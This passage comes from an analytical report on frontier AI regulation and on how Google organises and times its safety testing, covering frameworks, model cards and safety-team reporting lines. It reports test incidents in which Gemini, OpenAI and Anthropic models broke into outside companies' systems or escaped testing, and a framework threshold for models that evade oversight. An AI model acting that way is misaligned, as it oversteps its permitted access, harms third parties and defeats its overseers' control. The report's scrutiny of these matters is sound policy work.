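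The Commission also expects long cases. Under its draft procedure, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This helps a small office that needs time, but a fine in 2036 would have little effect on managers deciding about a launch in 2026.

Supporters reply that regulators can bring in or pay for the expertise they lack. A panel of scientists that includes Bengio advises the AI Office, New York charges developers for the cost of its office, and Illinois makes them pay for auditors. Supporters add that a regulator can find out that a promised test never took place without knowing more than the lab. This reply is convincing for missed tests and late reports, but less so for disputes over whether a test was good enough, where the company's own staff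 will usually know most.

The July incidents also exposed a gap in the EU Act, which largely exempts research before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that it does apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that reading in court. The American state laws are clearer on this point because they expressly cover risks from a company's internal use of its models.

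### Whether companies should write the rules they are held to

Under the state laws, a company writes its own framework and must then follow it. The framework must cover certain topics, such as the company's risk thresholds and its use of outside evaluators, but the laws set no minimum standard for any of them. A company that promises three outside tests and runs two has broken the law, but it could have legally run none if it had promised only to "consider" outside tests. The laws could therefore encourage lawyers to make safety commitments vaguer.

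Supporters answer that without such laws, a company could drop its commitments without telling anyone. A published justification gives journalists, customers and rival labs something to challenge, and publishing a false one is illegal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a wider move from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework, and the company chooses the auditor. Only the EU's approach answers the objection, because it sets duties that do not depend on what the company has promised.

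The small penalties in state law are a related weakness, since a $1 million fine will seldom outweigh the gain from an early launch. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine because a lawsuit can make internal documents public, but this holds only if attorneys general are willing to sue.

### States against Washington

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from writing their own. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

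Technology companies object mainly to having many different rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a single national standard in a December debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said conflicting rules burden small businesses most. He has a point about state AI laws in general, but the three frontier laws share most of their text and put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

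Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. Congress can, and California's law expressly yields to federal law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, the three main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, released an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

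Trahan's party won both houses of Congress that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the party's Senate total at 56 seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. The state laws will therefore probably stay in force through 2027 unless a court strikes them down. The EU also faces pressure from Washington, since Trump accuses it of using its technology laws against American companies.

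### What the first cases could show

No authority has yet fined a company under any of the four laws for breaking a safety commitment on a frontier model. The expected EU proceedings concern OpenAI and Anthropic, both standalone labs, so even a large fine would not show how the law works against a parent company like Alphabet. A case against Google would show this, particularly if the AI Office demanded changes that Google's own managers had rejected.

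Google's launches may provide evidence sooner. If Google releases the same Gemini model later in Europe than in the United States, or with more outside testing, and its records link the difference to the AI Act, the law is changing what the company does. A delay alone would prove little, because companies also hold back products in Europe over privacy and copyright.

Researchers can also compare the frameworks that companies published before and after California's law took effect. If companies have replaced firm promises with phrases such as "where appropriate", the critics will have been right about vagueness. From 2028, the Illinois audits will also show whether companies follow their frameworks, but full compliance will mean little if a framework requires almost nothing.

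## Whether it matters where safety staff report

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits, and much of what the auditors check will be the work of a company's own safety staff. Those staff run the tests, write up the results and tell managers when a model looks dangerous. Companies disagree about who should manage them, and Google has changed its approach more than once.

Safety staff who sit with the model builders see problems early, while they are still easy to fix, and hear about plans before anyone writes them down. But the people whose models they test decide their pay and promotions. Staff in another division escape that pressure, though they may lose touch with the builders. Their division also has its own aims. A policy department, for example, wants lawmakers to trust the company.

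The table lists the main changes at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

| Date | Team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Google's Ethical AI and fairness teams | Several managers in AI research | One head, Marian Croak, under Jeff Dean |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | AI product organisation | Closed |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | A team of its own | Members spread across other AI teams |
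| Early 2024 | Google's Responsible Innovation team | Compliance office in global affairs | Mostly in trust and safety, also in global affairs |
| April 2024 | Google's responsible-AI research teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | Google's responsibility team | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

### Four things a reporting line can change

A reporting line is the chain of managers above an employee. When a company moves a safety team to a new reporting line, it may change the team's access to unreleased models, its computing power, its freedom to publish and its power to stop a release, or only some of these, or none.

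Access matters because a model changes throughout its development. If a model is due for release in June, testers inside the lab might try an early version in March, while testers elsewhere might get only the near-final version in late May, when managers will resist any finding that means retraining it.

Testing also takes computing power. To learn whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers may have to run it thousands of times, or retrain a copy so that it stops refusing to answer. Google's researchers were waiting in line for chips in 2026, so a safety team without a guaranteed share of computing power could wait a long time.

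Freedom to publish determines whether outsiders learn what safety staff found. A manager has a reason to hold back a paper that makes their product look bad, but so does a manager responsible for the company's reputation.

A team could have all of this and still only be able to advise. The power to stop a release has to come from a rule or from an executive who will act on the team's advice.

A company can write rules that protect all four wherever safety staff report. For example, it could promise testers a copy of every model eight weeks before launch. But it is harder to write a rule that stops staff from worrying about their manager's next performance review of them.

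### Timnit Gebru's paper

Google's best-known dispute over freedom to publish involved a team inside its research division. Timnit Gebru, who had shown that facial recognition systems identify white people more accurately than Black people, co-led the Ethical AI team there. In 2020 she wrote a paper with University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described the risks of large language models, including racial bias. Google was already using such a model in its search engine (Fortune, 2020).

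Google executives told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*).

Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff. According to AI News (2021), he said Gebru had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google's internal review needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored relevant research. Dice (2020) quoted his complaint that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work on making them more efficient, and that it overlooked recent efforts to reduce bias.

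According to BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020), Gebru replied that her manager had approved the paper and that the review was opaque and irregular. Members of her team said in an open letter that just under half of Google's papers went to internal reviewers with a day's notice or less. If so, late submission was a poor reason to reject hers.

Dean may have been right about the missing research, but Google would have accepted the paper without its employees' names, and removing them would not have filled the gaps. Google's demand makes more sense if executives did not want the company to appear to endorse criticism of a technology it was selling. The paper still came out in March 2021, which would have been much harder without authors outside Google.

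More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter within days of Gebru's exit, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Two weeks later, a group of Google's AI researchers demanded new policies and new leaders. In February 2021, Google responded by putting the Ethical AI team and several fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. It also removed Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru, from their reporting line. But Croak reported to Dean, so the team still answered to the executive who had defended the rejection. The day after the announcement, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company.

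That May, Croak said Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200, without giving a date or a budget. A year later, former members of the team saw little progress, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022).

The case is good evidence that staff may not be free to criticise a technology when they depend on the managers of the people building it, but much weaker evidence that they would be freer in another division. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had started asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics. On at least three occasions, managers had told authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. If Gebru had worked in the policy division, she would have reported to some of the people reviewing such papers.

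### Google's two moves in 2024

Google also had a team outside its research division that reviewed AI products. The company set up this Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The team checked projects against the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its use of AI. According to BTW Media, it belonged to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, within global affairs.

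Working apart from the builders did not give Google's responsible AI innovation team much power. The team reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, including the chatbot Bard, but most Google teams did not have to consult it, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Two accounts of Bard's launch both indicate that the reviewers could not stop it. The *New York Times* reported that two reviewers had recommended against launching Bard and that Jen Gennai, who led the team, changed their assessment. Gennai said that she had corrected mistakes and added risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead.

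In early 2024 *Wired* reported that Google was splitting up the team and that Gennai had left. About 90 percent of the staff moved to trust and safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products. According to Digital Watch, trust and safety is also in global affairs, so most of the staff changed managers but stayed in the same division. Some employees took the move as a sign that Google cared less about its principles. They had more reason to worry about the reviews, because Google said the work would continue but gave few details of how.

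Pichai then moved other responsible-AI staff closer to the people who build the models, transferring the teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind in April 2024. This came two months after problems with Gemini's images that he had called "completely unacceptable", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. If a model's faults come from how a company trains it, the staff who look for faults can do more when they work beside the people training it.

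The two moves made sense together because staff who studied models joined the lab, and staff who applied rules to products joined a central team that dealt with every product. Google abandoned this arrangement two years later.

### The move to global affairs

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal email announcing that about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which runs Google's lobbying and public policy (Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*). The move took effect in early September, weeks after Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab.

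The team tests whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. Both kinds of work can produce results Google would rather not publicise. The weapons tests are central to Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence. They feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and therefore not know which questions to study, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. Google may have feared that too few people would be left to run the tests. Still, the requests show that these employees cared more about having access to the developers than about being separate from them.

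Google said that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". In 2024, Pichai had instead wanted such staff near the people building its AI. Either could be a good reason for deciding where they report, but Google has not explained publicly why the earlier one no longer applies.

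Google DeepMind kept its safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. This unsigned summary also reports that the transferred team will keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources. If that is right, computing power is not at issue for now, and the main dispute is over the team's access to models and their developers. The press accounts do not suggest that the team could stop a release before or after the move.

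Safety and policy work had already overlapped inside the lab. Stanford University's short biography *Tom Lue* describes him as a Google DeepMind vice president in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. The new arrangement puts the responsibility team in a division outside the lab.

There are practical arguments for the move. TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile* notes that much of the debate about model safety ends up in front of regulators. Google's policy staff will explain the tests better if they work with the testers. TecnoAndroid also takes the transfer of the whole team as a sign that the team's remit is intact. The move also means that the people who test Gemini no longer report to the executive responsible for delivering it.

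But the new managers have their own conflict of interest. Suppose the team finds that a model gives an amateur real help with a dangerous virus while global affairs is telling lawmakers that Google's voluntary testing makes a new law unnecessary. The head of the division would have a reason to want the finding described mildly. The division's lawyers, however, would know that misleading a regulator can lead to a fine, and they might insist on an accurate record. So the team may find it easier to get a result to regulators, who can demand it, than to the public.

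What staff can say in public depends partly on their contracts, which stay the same when they report to a new manager. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* described a British Google DeepMind contract that indefinitely barred an employee from criticising the company, even after leaving. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that Google says it does not enforce such terms against former staff and has dropped them from new contracts. Current staff want the older contracts changed too, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration at the London lab.

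There is no public evidence yet that the move has delayed a test or softened a finding. It is too early to expect much evidence, since a paper the team began in September might not be ready for a year.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft had a central office that wrote its rules for AI and a separate ethics and society team that helped product designers follow them. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 but only seven after Microsoft moved most of its members to product teams in an October 2022 reorganisation. Microsoft then laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

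Former members of the team told Platformer that product staff often did not know how the central office's rules applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them. The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator could hurt artists by copying their styles. Employees said Microsoft did not adopt their main suggestions, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response. Microsoft later said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The company therefore continued the work after closing the team best placed to notice when a product broke the rules.

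Microsoft's experience also suggests that a formal power to review releases can fail if product teams bypass it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft at first denied that its tests of Bing in India had used an early version of GPT-4, but in 2024 it confirmed to the *New York Times* that they had, and that the board had not reviewed the model beforehand.

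Meta went further than Microsoft in placing safety staff with the people building AI. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company. They would be close to the models, but would no longer share a manager whose main job was safety. If five of them each noticed the same small fault in a different product, it might take a long time for anyone to realise it was one problem.

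In 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of the risks in new products and features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. Automating a review removes the pressure a human reviewer may feel to protect their career. But the system's decision is based only on what the product team reports, and a team in a hurry may overlook an important risk.

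### Evidence from banks, factories and aircraft

Banks have employed risk staff for longer than AI labs have, and researchers have measured the effects of those staff's independence. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) that banks with strong and independent risk departments before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it.

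These banks were not chosen at random, and cautious directors may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid bad loans. Both studies measured harm to the bank, but an AI lab's safety staff are also supposed to look for harm to other people, which a board may care about less.

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids the first of these problems. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot separate the effect of independence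 from that of the rechecking.

Reporting to the board instead of to managers can also backfire. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose gave experienced internal auditors a hypothetical case of possible fraud. Auditors who would report to a board committee rated the risk of fraud lower than those who would report to managers. They felt that bringing bad news to the board was more dangerous for them personally, perhaps because it would embarrass the managers they still had to work with.

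Boeing's experience fits this result. US law lets some Boeing employees certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 company survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA called this an improvement but warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

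Together, these studies support making safety staff independent of the people whose work they check, as long as somebody also protects the staff's pay and jobs. None of them tested what happens when checkers join a lobbying department. Google's move gives the responsibility team that independence, since Kavukcuoglu no longer manages it, but its new managers have a different stake in the results. Reporting directly to the Risk and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board would be closer to what worked in the banks. Any decision to dismiss the team's leader or cut their pay could also require the committee's approval.

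### A comparison inside Google

Google moved one safety team and left others in Google DeepMind, so researchers can compare them. They could count the papers each group publishes about faults in Google's own models in the two years before September 2026 and the two years after. If the transferred team starts publishing fewer or milder papers and the Google DeepMind teams do not, the new reporting line is the likely cause. If both groups publish less, the cause is probably company-wide, such as stricter rules on what staff may publish. The groups study different subjects, so a small gap would mean little.

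Access is harder to observe from outside. Google could settle most of the argument by publishing the date when the responsibility team first received a working version of each frontier model, along with the model's release date. If the gap between those dates shrank after the move, say from ten weeks to three, the staff who objected would have been right about access. If the gap stayed the same or grew, Google would have a good answer to them.

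Neither comparison would show whether anyone acts on what the team finds. A better test would be a case where the team reports a serious risk and global affairs asks Kavukcuoglu to delay a launch. If he delayed it, that would suggest that a powerful division outside the lab can get safety staff a delay that their old managers might not have. If global affairs never passed the warning on, the team would have been better off in the lab, where it could have told the developers directly.

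## What release deadlines do to safety testing and disclosure

Safety staff need time to test a nearly finished model no matter who manages them, and the launch date limits how much time they get. A company can delay the launch, but if its rivals are close behind, each extra week of testing gives them another chance to launch first. The company may therefore cut a test that everyone in charge thinks is worth running.

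### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

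Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But the team was already going to win one race in n, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

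s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its safety alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where μ is 1. In that case, the least capable team could tie with the most capable team by dropping all precautions if the most capable team took every precaution.

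| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other and, to the researchers' surprise, when they know more about each other's progress. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. AI companies constantly get this information from public rankings of their models. The paper recommends merging teams to reduce their number, which Google did for its own reasons when it combined DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023.

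The model leaves out several things that would weaken the pressure on a company like Google. It assumes a single race with one winner, while Gemini competes in a long series of launches and a company that comes second still earns money. It also assumes that precautions always slow development, but some safety work improves the product. A bank, for instance, would rather buy an AI system that is hard to trick. In another respect, the model understates the danger, because it assumes that a team that causes a disaster gets nothing. A real company might keep most of its profits while other people suffered most of the harm.

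### When a four-week test pays

Whether a company gains or loses from a safety test can depend on how much of the harm from an accident it would bear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching first is worth 100 to a company and launching second is worth 40. A four-week safety test would cut its chance of being first from 60 percent to 45 percent, which lowers its expected payoff by 9 (15 percent of the 60-point difference). The test would also lower the chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm by two percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by 20.

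The test is clearly worth running for society, whose loss is probably less than 9 because a rival gains some of what the company gives up. But the company compares its own loss of 9 with only the share of the harm it would bear through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If that share is a quarter, the test saves the company 5, so it skips the test. If the share is half, the test saves it 10, so it runs the test. At 45 percent, the company is indifferent.

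If a closer rival means that the same four weeks cut the company's chance of being first by 20 points instead of 15, the company loses 12 by testing and skips the test even if it bears half the harm. But if a law made all companies run the test, each would lose very little by testing. The same managers with the same values could therefore run the test in one market and skip it in another.

### How Google clears a Gemini model

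Google's rules on severe risks are in its Frontier Safety Framework, last revised on 17 April 2026 according to Google DeepMind's website that July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) relies mainly on critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. The April revision added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

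| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Gives the same people enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Manipulation | None | Can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result |
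| AI research and loss of human control | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of control | Has sped up AI progress substantially; at a higher level, can replace any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |

A new model goes through five main steps:

1. During development, Google compares new versions with the last one it fully assessed, using general tests of ability.
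2. Before the first release outside the company, it runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each threshold. It sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels, so that it has some notice before a model reaches one.
3. If a model passes an alert threshold, Google studies the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching accounts for misuse or protecting the model better against theft.
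4. Google assesses the risk that remains. For a model at a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
5. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Google does not identify that function in the framework. Google said in its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google's AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on long-term questions.

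Google DeepMind has two older internal councils. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page, in a copy from before the August 2026 changes, describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the other, the AGI Safety Council.

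A member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objected that the framework's new governance section leaves out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. This matters most when a deadline is near. If Koray Kavukcuoglu can overrule the Launch Review forum, the person responsible for delivering Gemini on time also makes the final decision on whether it is safe to release.

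### What Google changed between 2024 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was the most specific version of the framework about when to test. The company aimed to test its models each time effective computing power, which takes better training methods into account, rose sixfold. It also aimed to test them after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. The table compares this version with the three later ones.

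| Version | When Google tests | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | At every sixfold rise in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim | Google "would put on hold" development or release, or add other protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after exceptional gains in ability | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Before the first outside release, and again after material gains | No outside release until a governance function finds the safety case adequate |
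| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but later versions need a new full assessment only if the gains could undermine Google's earlier conclusion | No outside release until a governance function accepts the remaining risk |

Google made several safety thresholds vaguer. In 2024, its example of a dangerous research model was one that tripled the pace of improvement in AI methods. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the example was a doubling of the rate of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gave no number. It also removed a cyberattack test based on whether a model cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten. The numbers gave outsiders something to check a model against, though they may have been more precise than the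 science allowed. A company close to a launch can more easily interpret a vague threshold in its own favor.

Google also removed the names of the bodies that would approve response plans. Version 2.0 listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but none of them appears in the two later versions.

Other changes made the rules stricter. Version 2.0 required Google to approve a safety case only before general release. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to other outside releases and to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. It also added manipulation to the risks covered. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for models at several critical levels, with measures against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals. The GovAI reviewer welcomed these measures and the new tracked levels, and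 judged version 3.1 an improvement overall.

Google now tests for more kinds of harm and must approve more kinds of release, but outsiders have fewer dates, numbers and names they can use to hold it accountable. None of the four versions sets a minimum time for testing.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Google can also take its competitors' models into account when it decides how much protection its own model needs. In version 2.0, this applied only to security against theft. Google extended it to safeguards against misuse in version 3.0 and kept it in version 3.1. Google reasons that if similar models with few safeguards are already public, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

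This reasoning is sound for a single release. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, a second model that gives the same help adds less danger than the first did. It can still add some if it reaches more people, or if the other company later fixes or withdraws its model.

The reasoning becomes dangerous when several companies use it. If a rival launches on Monday with weak protection against misuse, and Google has an equally capable model due on Friday, Google could decide that its own unfinished safeguards are good enough by comparison. The rival could then cite Google's model as a reason not to improve its own protection. In the earlier illustration, if Google decided that the rival had already caused three-quarters of the harm, the four-week test would save society only 5, and even a company that bore all the harm would skip it.

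OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, but promised to acknowledge publicly any use of it. Google's framework makes no such promise, so Google could rely on its clause without outsiders finding out. For models that can speed up AI research, Google lists rivals' models among the factors it weighs when judging security, but not when judging safeguards on use.

### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3

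Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, without a model card, the document that reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Seven weeks before the launch, Google DeepMind (2025) had called the Seoul commitments "an important step" towards common safety standards.

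Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. In it, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". It published detailed results on 28 April, almost five weeks after people began using the model. The results showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks but not the critical level. When Google updated the card on 9 May, the introduction no longer included the promise of regular reports.

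A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, worried that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original. That spring, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

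In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked for a timetable for future safety reports, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google told *TIME* magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also said that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had received the model only after its release.

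Because the card came out late, nobody outside Google could challenge the test results before the public had the model. Google may still have finished the tests before the launch and written them up afterwards. The institute's late access is more worrying, because any serious problem it found would have been in a model already in use.

Google handled the launch of Gemini 3 Pro much better. It released the model in November 2025 together with a model card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and took an exploratory approach to models that might act against human wishes. This time Google gave the AI Security Institute early access, and it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as private testers that had assessed the model.

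Google DeepMind also published later model cards on time. Its *Model cards* page shows when it last changed each card. For Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, that date is launch day, so each card must have been public by then.

Google became more punctual while competition intensified. Nolan reports that Gemini 3's success led OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency. Public criticism probably helped make Google more punctual, as did the EU and Californian laws that took effect around that time.

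Full safety reports remained rare. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed one only for Gemini 3 Pro, although the company had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This fits the policy of one report per model family, and it is what Bankston feared. The shorter cards for these models do also cover safety.

### Releases three weeks apart

Google released new versions of Gemini Flash, its smaller and cheaper line, in quick succession in 2026. The model cards for versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 are dated 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. If those dates are close to the launch dates, version 3.7 came out about 23 days after 3.6, and 3.8 about 20 days after 3.7.

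To finish a four-week test in a 20-day gap, staff would have to start it on an early version of the model. They may well do so, and automated tests can take only hours, so a short gap doesn't prove that testing was weak. But it leaves little time for slower work, such as asking a biologist to judge whether the model's advice would help someone make a virus.

Under its framework, Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mostly from the same original training run. A later version then needs a new full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier conclusion about risk. This saves staff from repeating tests on a model that has barely changed, but several improvements, each too small to require a new assessment, could add up to a large one. Google guards against this by comparing each version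 with the last one it fully assessed. However, the comparison relies on general tests of ability, which may miss a new skill in one dangerous field.

Fatigue may also be a problem. One Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said constant "crunch time" burns people out. Safety testers working at that pace are more likely to overlook an odd result or put off a difficult test until the next version.

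### A break-in during a test

During a test in May 2026, a Gemini model entered the computer systems of three companies. Google did not confirm this until September. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own models.

Google may have had good reasons to wait. Investigators need time to work out what a model did, and a company whose systems have been breached usually wants to fix them before the public finds out. But four months is a long time for either purpose, and customers who adopted Gemini models that summer had to decide before Google confirmed the incident.

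Under its own framework, Google had little duty to tell the public. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not removed. It sets no deadline for doing so and does not promise to announce accidents during tests. California requires a company to report losing control of a model only if someone is injured or killed.

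Release deadlines are only one possible cause of the delay in disclosing the break-in. In May, Google was promising customers a new flagship model within weeks, but news of a break-in would have been unwelcome even with no release approaching. The incident is stronger evidence that Google decides for itself when to disclose bad news than that competition made it stay silent.

### Two models Google held back

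Release deadlines did not override everything else at Google in the case of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google presented the model at its annual developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and by August it had missed three deadlines, according to Nolan. Google later shelved the model.

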